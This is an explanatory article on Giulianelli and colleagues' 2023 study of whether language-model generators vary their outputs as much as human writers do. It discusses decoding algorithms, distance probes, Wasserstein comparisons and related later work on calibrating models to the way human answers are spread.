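# Mario Giulianelli on evaluating language model generators against human production variability

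## The question and how the comparison works

Natural language generation is the field that builds systems to write text, such as translations, simplified sentences, stories and replies in a conversation. Few of these tasks have a single right answer, so people given the same input write different things. In *What Comes Next?*, Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) use the term "production variability" for how much the texts written for the same input differ. They asked whether a neural text generator, run many times on one input, varies its texts as much as people do, or too little or too much.

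Mario Giulianelli and Joris Baan share first authorship of the paper. They and their co-authors Wilker Aziz and Raquel Fernández were at the University of Amsterdam, and Barbara Plank, also a co-author, was at LMU Munich and the IT University of Copenhagen. The paper appeared at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, in Singapore in December 2023. Giulianelli was then completing a doctorate at Amsterdam under Fernández and is now associate professor of computational linguistics at University College London. The study is also a chapter of his thesis, *Neural Models of Language Use* (2023), which is about whether neural networks can simulate human language use.

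That wider interest explains why the target is human variability. To be a good model of how people write, a generator should vary as people do. The paper accepts that the desirable level of variation can differ from the human level in particular applications. For example, a company that sells a translation tool may want less variety than ten translators would produce.

### Why people's texts differ

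First, people differ in what they set out to do, which linguists call the communicative goal. Fernández (2024), in *Large language models & human language processing*, gives the example of a customer who says "I want to send this small parcel to Canada." The five human replies are all sensible but do different things. One asks to whom, one asks for the address, one offers a choice of sea or air, one states that delivery takes 10 to 14 working days, and one asks what the customer wants done.

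Translation leaves almost no such freedom, because the source text determines what the translator has to convey. Translations still vary, because the same goal can be achieved with different wordings. For the English phrase "reacted cautiously", human translators wrote "vorsichtig reagiert", "zurückhaltend reagiert" and "mit Vorsicht reagiert", among others. Giulianelli's thesis gives the everyday example of a man who is cold and can say "Could you please close the window?" or just "Close the window". The goal is the same, but the short version takes less effort and risks giving offence.

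In a related account, *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023) add a step before these. A writer must first interpret the input, which can be ambiguous. For example, "the fish is ready to eat" may describe a meal or a hungry fish. Two people can then write different texts because they interpreted the input differently. A single writer who does the task twice may well write two different texts too.

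Giulianelli and colleagues treat the resulting spread as aleatoric uncertainty, which belongs to the task itself and would remain however much one knew. The standard example, used in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), is a fair coin, for which no amount of further data can improve on a forecast of 50% heads. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data can reduce it. On this view, a generator that divides its probability among the five replies about the parcel represents the task correctly, and the division is not a failure to learn the answer. Being certain of one reply would be an error.

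Baan and colleagues, a group that includes four of the five people who wrote *What Comes Next?*, dispute this label. They argue that the usual pair of terms conflates where uncertainty comes from (the data or the model) with whether anyone can reduce it. Human variability comes from the data, yet stricter instructions to the writers will reduce it. The human variability used as the target therefore depends on who the writers are and what instructions they receive. A person who has to supply several distinct replies may strain for variety, as Giulianelli and colleagues acknowledge, while people who work independently may all settle on the first answer that comes to mind.

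### What a text generator is

A text generator has two parts, a language model and a decoding algorithm. The language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The decoding algorithm uses those probabilities to pick a token. The system adds that token to the text and repeats the process until it reaches an end marker or a length limit. Both parts affect how much the finished texts vary, so one language model with two decoding algorithms makes two different generators.

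The study covered five decoding algorithms. To see how they differ, suppose that after the word "Sure" a model gives probability 0.50 to "go", 0.20 to "why", 0.15 to "please", 0.10 to "no" and 0.05 to "haha".

| Decoding algorithm | Rule | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased (ancestral) sampling | Draw each token with exactly the probability the model gives it | All five tokens keep their probabilities |
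| Temperature scaling | Sharpen or flatten the probabilities, then draw | At temperature 0.5, "go" rises to 0.77 and "haha" falls below 0.01 |
| Top-k sampling | Keep the k most probable tokens, rescale them to sum to 1, then draw | With k = 2, "go" has 0.71 and "why" 0.29 |
| Nucleus (top-p) sampling | Keep the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescale, then draw | With p = 0.8, "go", "why" and "please" remain |
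| Locally typical sampling | Keep the tokens whose surprisal is closest to the average surprisal at that point, until their probabilities pass a threshold; rescale, then draw | With a threshold of 0.3, only "why" and "please" remain |

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a token's probability, so an unlikely token has a high surprisal. In the last row, locally typical sampling has excluded the most likely token, "go", because it is too predictable. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, designed the method on the theory that speakers avoid words that carry very little information as well as words that carry very much. Nucleus sampling addresses a different problem. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Tokens* that a fixed k excludes reasonable tokens when many are plausible and includes poor ones when only a few are, whereas the size of the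 nucleus changes with the distribution.

Four of the five rules therefore depart from the model's own probabilities. This makes sense because readers often find text from unbiased sampling incoherent, but a rule that removes unlikely tokens may also remove some of the variety that people show. The comparison excludes deterministic methods such as greedy search, which always takes the most probable token. It returns the same text on every run, so there is no variation to measure.

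### One output against one reference

Researchers commonly evaluate a generator automatically by scoring how similar one output is to a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same input. BLEU and ROUGE, two long-standing metrics, count the words and phrases that the two texts share. In the parcel example, suppose the reference is "To whom?" and the generator replies "Okay, can I get the address?" The replies share no words, so the generator scores zero, even though a person also wrote the second reply and it asks for much the same information.

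More references help, but a generator that always gives the same good reply can still get the same score for a single output as one that gives a hundred different good replies. An evaluator has to sample each generator repeatedly to tell them apart.

Some earlier evaluations compared whole distributions, but usually across an entire test set at once. They might compare, for example, how often rare words appear in all the machine text and in all the human text. Errors can cancel out in such totals, so a generator that is far too repetitive on half of its inputs and far too erratic on the other half may look about right overall. Giulianelli and colleagues compare the distributions separately for each input, then look at the results across the test set.

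### From texts to distances

The procedure for one input runs as follows.

1. Collect several human texts for the input, and sample several texts from the generator. The study used up to ten human texts (five for dialogue) and ten samples.
2. Choose a distance between two texts, which gives 0 for texts that are alike in the chosen respect and 1 for texts that have nothing in common.
3. Measure the distance between pairs of human texts. These values form H, the human production variability.
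4. Measure the distance between pairs of the generator's own texts. These values form M, the generator's self-variability.
5. Measure the distance between generated texts and human texts. These values form C, the cross-variability.
6. Compare M with H, and compare C with H.

The number of pairs grows faster than the number of texts. Ten texts give 45 pairs (10 × 9 / 2) and five give 10, so the estimate of human variability is much rougher when fewer people have written. Comparing ten generated texts with ten human ones gives 100 pairs for C.

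For an input x, the three definitions are H(x) = k(Y, Y), M(x) = k(Ŷ, Ŷ) and C(x) = k(Ŷ, Y), where k is the distance, Y is a human text and Ŷ is a generated one. The two Ys in k(Y, Y) are separate draws from the same source, not a single text compared with itself, which would always give a distance of 0. H(x) is the whole distribution of distances that such draws produce.

The paper calls each distance a probe, and it uses three.

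The lexical probe measures the share of n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that do not match between two texts. For example, "Sure! Go ahead." and "Yes! Sure." are two human replies to someone who has to answer a business call. If we ignore punctuation and capitals, the replies contain five words in total. "Sure" occurs in both, but "go", "ahead" and "yes" each occur in only one, so the distance is 3/5, or 0.6. None of the two-word runs match ("sure go", "go ahead", "yes sure"), so the distance for n = 2 is 1.

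The syntactic probe does the same with part-of-speech tags instead of words. "The dog slept" and "A child laughed" have a lexical distance of 1 because they share no words, but a syntactic distance of 0 because both consist of a determiner, a noun and a verb.

The semantic probe uses a separate neural network to turn each text into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings in similar directions. It then measures the cosine distance between two embeddings, which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. If the embeddings don't capture a difference in meaning, the probe won't measure it as variability.

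Using all three probes is useful even on tiny examples. The other three human replies about the business call were "Okay! Please.", "Well! Go on." and "Sure, why not!" Of the ten lexical distances among the five replies, six are 1, two are 0.67 and two are 0.6, for a mean of 0.85, so the replies share few words. But they all tell the speaker to take the call and differ almost entirely in wording. An evaluator using only the lexical probe would wrongly conclude that people disagreed.

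### What the two comparisons catch

The method uses both M and C because a generator can match human variability (H) on one but not the other. If a translation system returns the same sound translation ten times, its self-variability distances are all 0, far below those of human translators. Its cross-variability may still be close to H, because one decent translation is about as far from the translators' versions as those versions are from each other. A dialogue system, on the other hand, might answer the business call with ten rewordings of one irrelevant complaint. Its replies could be as close in meaning to one another as the human replies are, so M would match H on the semantic probe, and only the distances to the human texts would reveal the problem.

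The aim is for cross-variability, C, to be distributed like human variability, H. This differs from metrics such as BLEU, which reward an output for being as close as possible to a reference. If people's stories for a prompt are about 0.7 apart, a generator whose stories are 0.3 from the human ones misses the target, because its stories are closer to the human stories than the human stories are to each other.

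Matching the human distances on every probe does not guarantee quality. Giulianelli and colleagues read the outputs and found that a generator can reproduce these distances and still write replies that nobody would accept. They offer the probes as a complement to other evaluation, and suggest that others could use distances for readability, toxicity or emotional tone instead.

### Why not entropy

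Entropy is the usual one-number summary of how uncertain a probability distribution is. It is the average surprisal of an outcome, which is high when many outcomes are about equally likely and zero when one is certain. The paper gives several reasons for not using it.

An exact value can't be computed for whole texts, because the number of possible texts is unlimited and each token's probability depends on everything before it. With unbiased sampling, the value can be estimated by drawing many texts, looking up the probability the model gave to each, and averaging the surprisals. Giulianelli and colleagues say that for most of the other decoding algorithms, the probability of a finished text is hard or impossible to obtain. That seems too strong, because Meister and colleagues write out the rescaled probabilities for top-k, nucleus and locally typical sampling, and multiplying them along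 a sampled sequence of tokens gives its probability.

The main obstacle is estimating human entropy, because nobody has a formula for the probability that a person will write a given story. Researchers have only a handful of stories that people wrote. Estimating the entropy would require a model that already imitates people perfectly, and the comparison tests whether any model does.

Even if entropy were available, it would be a poor guide, because a generator that produces "yes" and "yes, of course" equally often has the same entropy as one that produces "yes" and "no" equally often. The semantic probe is meant to distinguish such cases. It also requires only texts, which both people and generators can supply.

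### Measuring the gap

The simplest way to compare the distances is to subtract the mean of H from the mean of M. The result is positive when the generator's texts vary more than people's and negative when they vary less. The sign is useful because too much variety and too little are different faults. But very different sets of distances can have the same mean. Suppose the human distances for an input are {0.4, 0.5, 0.6} and the model's are {0.1, 0.5, 0.9}. Both average 0.5, so the difference is 0, even though the human texts all differ from each other to a similar, moderate degree, while some pairs of the generator's texts are nearly duplicates and others have almost nothing in common.

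The Wasserstein distance detects this difference. It is the average amount by which the values in one set must move to match the other. For two sets of equal size, this is the average gap between values paired in sorted order. Here, 0.1 moves by 0.3 to reach 0.4, 0.5 stays where it is, and 0.9 moves by 0.3 to reach 0.6, so the average over the three values is 0.2. The result is in the same units as the probe, so 0.2 means that distances between texts are typically off by a fifth of the full scale. When the sets differ in size, as 45 human pairs and 100 cross pairs do, each value carries an equal share of its own set's weight and the same logic applies. The Wasserstein distance also doesn't require grouping the values into bins first, as total variation distance, another common measure of the gap between distributions, would.

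The Wasserstein distance has no sign, so it does not show whether the model's texts vary too much or too little. If the model's distances were {0.6, 0.7, 0.8}, the Wasserstein distance to the human set would again be 0.2, this time because every pair of generated texts is too far apart. The mean difference, now +0.2, distinguishes the two cases, so the paper reports both measures. Another reason for reporting both is that some of the paper's distributions had more than one peak, which a mean describes badly. Such peaks occur when replies fall into a few distinct groups, with short distances within a group and long ones between groups.

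### The human control group

A Wasserstein distance of 0.05 is hard to interpret in isolation. Even two groups of people doing the same task will not produce identical sets of distances, so a distance of 0 is not a realistic target. To measure how far apart such groups are, Giulianelli and colleagues split the human texts for each input into two disjoint sets, computed the distances within each set, and took the Wasserstein distance between the results. This comparison is the human control group.

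The answer depends on the task and the probe. On the semantic probe, the average distance between two groups of people was 0.051 in storytelling and 0.026 in text simplification. A generator at a distance of 0.05 from people would be about as close to them as other people are in storytelling, but about twice as far away in text simplification.

The control probably favors generators slightly. Splitting ten texts evenly leaves five in each group, which gives ten pairs per group instead of 45, and smaller samples tend to be further apart by chance. Five texts are too few to split, since a group of two gives only one distance and a group of three gives three. The paper therefore has no control group for dialogue, and no human figure to compare with its distances for that task.

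## What the 2023 experiments found

Giulianelli and colleagues chose four tasks that leave the writer different amounts of freedom, and ran one language model on each.

| Task | Inputs | Human texts per input | Average human text | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, English to German | 500 sentences from WMT-14 | 10, from ten translators | 22 words | OpusMT |
| Text simplification | 2,000 sentences from ASSET | 10, from ten crowdworkers | 20 words | Flan-T5-large, fine-tuned on ASSET |
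| Storytelling | 759 prompts from WritingPrompts | At least 5, from Reddit users | 660 words | GPT-2-large, fine-tuned on WritingPrompts |
| Dialogue | 1,028 conversations from DailyDialog++ | 5, from two or three annotators | 11 words | DialoGPT |

WMT-14 is a set of test sentences from a 2014 translation workshop. WritingPrompts comes from a Reddit forum where users post prompts and others reply with stories. A "fine-tuned" model has been trained further on texts from the task.

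It is unclear which version of DialoGPT the experiments used. The paper's text names the medium version, but its results tables say "large", and Fernández lists a large version fine-tuned on the corpus that the test conversations came from. All four models tested are small and old by today's standards.

### How much people varied

People varied least in translation and simplification, where they had to preserve the content of a source sentence. Translations of the same sentence differed more in wording and meaning, while simplifications differed more in syntax. The syntactic variety probably comes from ASSET's instructions, which required writers to use a range of rewriting operations.

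Dialogue varied most on all three probes. Many pairs of replies shared no words, though some still had similar meanings. Stories varied nearly as much as dialogue in wording and meaning, but their syntax varied about as little as that of translations.

Stories vary less than dialogue, which is surprising because a prompt seems to leave a writer at least as much freedom as a conversation does. Giulianelli and colleagues suggest that Reddit users had read each other's stories before writing their own. Length probably matters too, because two 11-word replies can easily have no words in common, while two longer texts on any subject will both contain "the", "and" and the usual sequences of nouns and verbs. The lexical and syntactic probes are therefore a poor way to rank tasks by how open-ended they are, unless the texts are of similar length.

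### Where the generators varied too little or too much

The table gives the average differences from human variability under unbiased sampling, in the order lexical, syntactic, semantic. A negative number means the distances are smaller than those between human texts.

| Task | Self-variability minus human | Cross-variability minus human |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | −0.249, −0.152, −0.129 | −0.031, −0.010, −0.014 |
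| Simplification | −0.042, −0.048, −0.017 | −0.019, −0.024, −0.007 |
| Storytelling | −0.001, +0.069, +0.004 | +0.035, +0.067, +0.050 |
| Dialogue | +0.060, +0.041, +0.065 | +0.067, +0.051, +0.079 |

The paper concludes that generators vary too little in constrained tasks and too much in open-ended ones. The measured differences from human variability mostly point in those directions, but their sizes are very uneven. OpusMT's translations vary far too little, while Flan-T5's simplifications vary only a little too little. DialoGPT's replies vary somewhat too much on every probe. GPT-2's stories vary too much almost entirely in syntax, and their variability in wording and meaning is close to that of human stories. The paper calls the excess in stories and dialogue moderate, but Giulianelli calls it slight in his thesis, which fits the numbers better.

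The experiments are also weak evidence that the openness of a task causes the error, because each of the four tasks used a different model. OpusMT and GPT-2, for example, differ in architecture, training data and training method as well as in task. Testing the effect of openness would require running the same model on several tasks, or several models on each task.

The translation result also has problems. OpusMT's developers trained it with label smoothing, which reserves a little probability for every token, including poor ones. That should make unbiased samples more erratic, yet on the inputs with the worst fit, the samples were mostly identical or nearly so. Giulianelli and colleagues mention that label smoothing distorts samples, but don't explain why these samples were so uniform. The paper also names only an English part-of-speech tagger and an English sentence-embedding model, although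 the translations are in German. The lexical figure doesn't depend on either tool, so it is the safest of the three.

Cross-variability in translation is much closer to the human level. The lexical gap is −0.031, compared with a difference of 0.023 between two groups of human translators.

### The same spread around a different center

GPT-2's stories differ from each other in wording and meaning about as much as people's stories do. But they differ more from people's stories than people's stories differ from each other. This could happen if, for example, GPT-2's stories are about different things.

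For the semantic probe, the appendix of the paper contains enough numbers to work out the size of this displacement, although the paper itself doesn't do so. Rescale every sentence embedding to length 1, which leaves cosine distances unchanged. The cosine distance between two embeddings is then 1 minus their dot product. Let a be the average embedding of the generated texts for an input and b the average embedding of the human texts. Over independent pairs, the mean distances are:

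- M = 1 − a·a
- H = 1 − b·b
- C = 1 − a·b

It follows that 2C − M − H = a·a − 2a·b + b·b, the squared distance between a and b. It also equals 2(C − H) − (M − H), so it can be calculated from the differences in the table. For stories it is 2 × 0.050 − 0.004 = 0.096, or about 0.097 with unrounded figures. For simplification it is only 0.002, so the average embedding of the generated simplifications is almost the same as that of the human ones.

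Translation's displacement is 0.100, about as high as that of stories, but for a different reason. A generator that always returned the same human translation would also be displaced, because any single translation differs from the average of ten, and its expected squared distance from the human average would be H. At a temperature of 0.75, M was 0.148 below H, and M can't be negative, so H must be at least 0.148. OpusMT's displacement is smaller than that, so its lack of variety is enough to explain it. GPT-2's stories vary as much as people's, so a lack of variety can't explain their displacement. They differ systematically from human stories, whether in subject, style or coherence.

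The calculation is valid only if the study never paired a text with itself. A text is at distance 0 from itself, so counting such pairs would lower M and H but not C, making the generated texts look displaced even if they were not. With ten texts on each side, the error would be a ninth of the sum of the reported M and H, which for stories could be as large as the whole effect.

The paper doesn't describe how the pairs were formed, but the simplification scores rule out self-pairs in that task. Under one decoding setting, M was 0.094 below H on the semantic probe, so H must be at least 0.094. Under unbiased sampling, M was only 0.017 below H, so M must be at least 0.077. Self-pairs would then have produced an apparent displacement of at least 0.019, but the actual figure is 0.002. The other tasks presumably used the same pairing method. Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) released the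 variability scores in *whatsnext-scores*, so others can examine this further.

### What the decoding algorithm changes

Giulianelli and colleagues next varied the decoding algorithm and measured the Wasserstein distance between cross-variability and human variability for each input. These are the averages for unbiased sampling, with those for the human control group in parentheses.

| Task | Lexical | Syntactic | Semantic |
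|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.068 (0.043) | 0.056 (0.035) | 0.043 (0.028) |
| Simplification | 0.048 (0.043) | 0.056 (0.050) | 0.028 (0.026) |
| Storytelling | 0.053 (0.026) | 0.082 (0.031) | 0.079 (0.051) |
| Dialogue | 0.083 (none) | 0.085 (none) | 0.097 (none) |

The paper describes the generators as "in the same ballpark" as people because all these distances are below 0.1. That is fair for simplification, where Flan-T5 is almost as close to people as people are to each other. But 0.1 is a generous limit when two groups of people are only 0.026 to 0.051 apart. OpusMT's distances are about 1.6 times the human ones, and GPT-2's are 1.6 to 2.7 times.

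Most of the other settings made little difference. In translation, top-k sampling, nucleus sampling and a temperature of 0.75 all stayed within 0.003 of unbiased sampling. The paper concludes that unbiased sampling matches human variability best in every task except dialogue, but in its tables for stories, locally typical sampling with a threshold of 0.2 did slightly better on all three probes.

At a temperature of 0.5, the syntactic distance for stories rose from 0.082 to 0.181, even though the stories became more alike in wording and meaning. Repetition is a likely cause. At low temperatures, models like GPT-2 often repeat a phrase until they reach the length limit, and two texts that repeat different phrases share few sequences of tags. The translation scores at 0.5 probably contain an error, because a lower temperature should make outputs more uniform, yet the translations varied much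 more in meaning at 0.5 than at 0.75.

The finding that decoding matters little also depends on measuring cross-variability. In simplification, locally typical sampling at 0.2 raised the lexical distance only from 0.048 to 0.069. For self-variability, the same change raised it from 0.075 to 0.217, which is about five times the distance between two groups of people. A threshold that low leaves few tokens to choose from at each step, so the simplifications become nearly identical. Cross-variability changes little when this happens, and it would also fail to detect a system that repeats one good translation.

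In dialogue, the same setting brought DialoGPT no closer to human variability in the average conversation. The average Wasserstein distance stayed at 0.113, although the average excess in semantic self-variability fell from 0.065 to 0.016. Excesses in some conversations can cancel shortfalls in others when the excess is averaged, but not when the Wasserstein distance is.

### Individual inputs

The method gives a result for each input, so Giulianelli and colleagues could look up the inputs with the worst fit and read the texts.

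One of the translated sentences was "Several companies have thus far reacted cautiously when it comes to hiring." The ten human translators rendered "reacted cautiously" in six ways. All ten of OpusMT's translations contained "vorsichtig reagiert", which is good German.

Some of the variation among the human translations is error. Of the full translations that Fernández shows, one begins "Viele Firmen" ("many companies"), and another has the companies responding with "Vorsichtsmaßnahmen" ("precautionary measures"). A generator that matched the translators exactly would make such errors at the same rate, so for a translation tool, part of the gap between its variability and theirs is desirable.

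Dialogue is the most varied task on average, but some contexts allow little variation. When a speaker says they really need to take a business call, there is little to do except agree, as all five people did in two or three words. DialoGPT mostly produced longer statements, such as "You don't need a business call. You need a friend". Giulianelli and colleagues attribute such failures to a poor choice of dialogue act, which is what a reply does, such as agreeing, asking or refusing. DialoGPT had not learned that this context allows only one or two acts. Some other poor fits to human variability came from very short generic replies like "haha" and "Ahem", but fluent, unsuitable replies were a more common cause.

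The paper shows that a good fit can include unsuitable replies, using a conversation in which someone proposes marriage. DialoGPT's replies were at about the right distances from the human ones, but they included "If you want to have a hug?" and a remark about the strength or weakness of "the plot". The probes measure how far apart texts are, and an absurd answer can be as far from a sensible one as two sensible answers are from each other.

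For storytelling, the paper discusses a prompt that asks for a history-book entry about a fictional world and requires all replies to be set in the same world and fit together. The Reddit users could read earlier entries and reuse details from them, so their stories were similar. GPT-2 had only the prompt, and its stories varied much more. Giulianelli and colleagues see this as a lack of situational grounding. The comparison is also unfair, because the people and the model had different input. With only the prompt, people would probably have invented very different worlds too.

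### Limits of the data

The shared-world prompt is an extreme example of how much the human target depends on the writers' circumstances. DailyDialog++ is the least natural of the four datasets. Each annotator wrote one to three replies to the same conversation and was told to avoid generic answers such as "Sure" and to write at least 8 to 10 words. The annotators did not always comply, as the replies about the business call show. If writing several replies made people strain for variety, ordinary conversation varies less than the dataset, and DialoGPT's real excess is larger than the table indicates. The ban on generic answers has a less predictable effect. It removes common replies, so a generator that gives them at a natural rate will look wrong.

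DialoGPT has the largest distances under unbiased sampling, but the experiments had no control group for dialogue, so it is impossible to tell how much of those distances is sampling noise.

None of the datasets separates how much one person varies from how much people differ from one another. The ten translations of a sentence come from ten translators, so a generator that behaved like a single consistent translator would count as too uniform. That is a fault only if the generator should imitate a population rather than one person. Giulianelli and colleagues point out that the same probes would work on repeated texts from one writer, but they did not collect any.

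Text length also limits the story results. Human stories in the dataset average about 660 words, and the shortest has 101. Generated texts were capped at 100 tokens, or roughly 95 words, so GPT-2 couldn't produce a story of ordinary length. The paper doesn't report whether the human stories were shortened to match, but the scores suggest they were. Longer texts share more of their common words, so if the human stories had been left at full length, the generated ones should have looked far more varied in vocabulary, but the actual lexical difference was −0.001.

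If the study shortened the stories, its results cover only their openings, and GPT-2 might have differed more from human writers later on. If it didn't, the difference in length could explain some of the excess syntactic variability and some of the shift in semantic variability.

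## Calibration to people, and what later models show

Giulianelli and colleagues measured distances between texts because two people rarely write the same story or even the same translation. When people choose from a few labels or supply a single word, the same answers recur, so researchers can directly compare the proportion of people who give each answer with the probability a model assigns to it. If the two agree, the model is calibrated to human uncertainty.

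### Two meanings of calibration

In machine learning, calibration usually means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated classifier that gives its top answer a probability of 0.9 on each of 100 questions should be right on about 90 of them. The standard measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers group questions by the model's confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

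ECE requires every question to have a correct answer. When annotators disagree, researchers often treat the majority's answer as correct. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed that this practice penalizes a model for accurately predicting how people's answers are split. Suppose that on every question, 60% of people answer A and 40% answer B.

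| Model's probabilities | ECE against the majority answer | Total variation distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| 60% A, 40% B | 0.4 | 0 |
| 100% A | 0 | 0.4 |

The first model's distribution over answers matches people's exactly. Its top answer always agrees with the majority, so its accuracy is 1, but its confidence is 0.6. The second model has no gap between confidence and accuracy, yet it leaves out the view of 40% of people. The total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, which for the second model is (0.4 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.4.

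Baan and colleagues propose computing the TVD for each question separately. They also suggest comparing entropies, which is a weaker test. A model that gives A 40% and B 60% has the same entropy as the people in the example, even though it favors the other answer and its TVD is 0.2.

They tested the argument on about 1,500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An "oracle" that outputs the exact human proportions had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that they fine-tuned for the task, had a better ECE of 0.14. The oracle's accuracy is always 1, so its ECE is 1 minus the average share of people who chose the most common answer, which must have been 75%. ChaosNLI consists of pairs that had already divided a smaller group of annotators, so the oracle's ECE would be lower on ordinary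 data.

Adjusting RoBERTa's temperature, a common remedy for poor calibration, cut its ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average TVD from people only fell from 0.26 to 0.22. ECE alone would therefore make the problem look almost solved. The adjustment produced fewer very bad matches to the human proportions, but also fewer near-perfect ones.

The two kinds of calibration also require conflicting interpretations of a probability. If a model gives two answers 50% each, this may reflect an even split among people or the model's uncertainty about which answer is correct. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, argue that one distribution can't express both. They propose using it to represent variation among people and estimating the risk of error separately, for example with an error-predicting module. They also point out that a model can minimize ECE by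 ignoring the input and always predicting the overall label frequencies. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the model's prediction for any single input.

### Guessing the next word

Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, applied the same idea to language models. They used the Provo Corpus, which contains 55 short English passages. At each of 2,687 points in these passages, about 40 people guessed the next word from the text so far. Ilia and Aziz sampled continuations from each model, kept the first complete word of each, and compared how often each word appeared with how often people guessed it. As a control, they split the human guesses into two groups and compared those with each other.

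| Source of the guesses | ECE against the author's word | Average TVD from people |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the people | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| GPT-2 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 at temperature 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), asked 40 times | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| ChatGPT, asked once for 40 words | 0.10 | 0.82 |

All of these models are now obsolete, and the BLOOM and ChatGPT results cover only 669 and 500 of the contexts, respectively. The disagreement between ECE and TVD matters more than these limits. GPT-2 is better calibrated than people by ECE. Lowering its temperature made its ECE far worse but slightly reduced its TVD from people. ChatGPT's lists of 40 words had about the same ECE as the human group but the largest TVD of all.

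Much of the TVD of 0.42 between two groups of people is sampling noise, because each group contributed only about 20 guesses per context. To make the gap to GPT-2 easier to interpret, Ilia and Aziz replaced some of GPT-2's distributions with human ones. They had to replace about 60% of them before the TVDs resembled those between people. GPT-2 did worst where people's guesses varied most, and much better where the context left few options, such as when completing a fixed verb phrase.

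The models' high TVDs show that they chose different words from people, or the same words in different proportions, but not whether they varied too much or too little. Even a model with no variety can do fairly well on TVD. When scored against their own most common guess, people had an ECE of 0.60. Their accuracy on that test is 1 by definition, so the most common guess must have had an average share of 40%. A model that always gave that guess would have a TVD of 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 from people, slightly better than any model in the table.

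Some of the gap may also come from comparing the words people write with the words people guess. GPT-2 learned to predict what authors wrote, and its ECE of 0.02 suggests that its confidence in those predictions is about right. The people in the Provo study guessed what an author would write. If authors' words were distributed like readers' guesses, the proportions of those guesses should also be well calibrated against the authors' words, but their ECE was 0.11 to 0.14. Small samples explain part of that error, because they exaggerate the share of the top guess. Ilia and Aziz fine-tuned GPT-2 on some of the Provo passages, which left its TVD at 0.66. Unfamiliar subject matter is therefore an unlikely cause of the gap, but the fine-tuning did not remove the difference between writing and guessing, because the passages contain only authors' words.

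### Training on many people's answers

Ilia and Aziz suspected that models fail to match people because training text rarely shows more than one continuation of the same context. Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025) tested this in *Learning to vary* by fine-tuning two models on the Provo guesses. The models were GPT-2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned (trained further to follow requests). The table gives the average TVD from people on passages held out from training.

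| Training | GPT-2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| The authors' words | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| The most common human guess | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| All human guesses | 0.550 | 0.499 |
| Two groups of people, for comparison | 0.443 | 0.443 |

Training on all the guesses closed 85% of Mistral's gap to the human level and 35% of GPT-2's. Training on the original writers' words hardly helped either model, which fits the idea that writing and guessing differ.

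Training on only the most common guess produced about 80% of Mistral's improvement and 90% of GPT-2's, as one would expect if a model can get a TVD near 0.60 just by learning people's favorite word. Adding the rest of the distribution noticeably lowered Mistral's TVD further, from 0.563 to 0.499.

Groot and colleagues also wrote a small test of factual questions with one right answer each. After training on all the guesses, Mistral gave the right answer less often, while GPT-2 improved moderately from a low starting point. A model that has learned to spread its answers may also do so when only one is right.

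Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, found a similar tradeoff with mathematical targets. They fine-tuned 12 models to produce random numbers from specified distributions. The typical error fell by a factor of two to four on kinds of distribution absent from training. The models also gave more varied answers to requests such as naming a random city, but some became worse at arithmetic reasoning. The experiment shows that developers can train a model to follow a known distribution, but for most writing tasks nobody knows the human distribution well enough to use it as a training target.

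### Stories and other whole texts

Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025), in *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, returned to the storytelling task with newer models. They took 500 prompts from WritingPrompts, each with ten human stories, and generated 100,000 stories using four models and five decoding settings. The models were two base models, GPT2-XL and Gemma-2B, and two instruction-tuned models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

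For each prompt, the researchers separately averaged the lexical, syntactic and semantic distances among the ten stories from one source. These three averages are the prompt's coordinates in a three-dimensional space, so the 500 prompts give 500 points per source. The researchers then compared the smallest convex shape around the human points with the one around each model's points.

The volume of such a shape measures how much the variety of stories changes from prompt to prompt, not how varied the stories for one prompt are. A generator whose stories were always as varied as the average set of human stories would have a volume of zero. The instruction-tuned models' shapes averaged 172% of the human volume and the base models' 49%. Garces Arias and colleagues interpret the larger shapes as broader exploration, but a model could get a large shape by writing near-duplicates for some prompts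 and very different stories for others.

The best score for agreement with people was 0.434 on a scale from 0 to 1, for Gemma-2B at a temperature of 0.7. The meaning of this number is unclear because the paper defines the score as the overlap between the corners of the two shapes, but lists overlap separately in its results, where it never exceeds 0.033. The corners are also the most unusual prompts, so a few outliers can have a large effect on the score.

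The base models scored 0.274 on average and the instruction-tuned models 0.305, a difference that was not significant. This is weak evidence that instruction tuning makes no difference, because the study tested only two models of each kind and did not include both the base and tuned versions of any model. It also measured only self-variability, not how far the generated stories were from the human ones.

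In the 2023 study, GPT-2's stories varied about as much as people's or more, but the paper wrongly says the study found too little diversity in them.

In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) compared people with seven instruction-tuned models of 8 to 70 billion parameters in five registers, or situations of language use. They counted 67 grammatical features, such as past-tense verbs and nominalizations, in 600 texts per source and register, then added up the variances of the features. The models tended to vary more than people in spoken conversation and less in how-to articles, fiction, news and academic writing, though two models were within the human range for academic writing.

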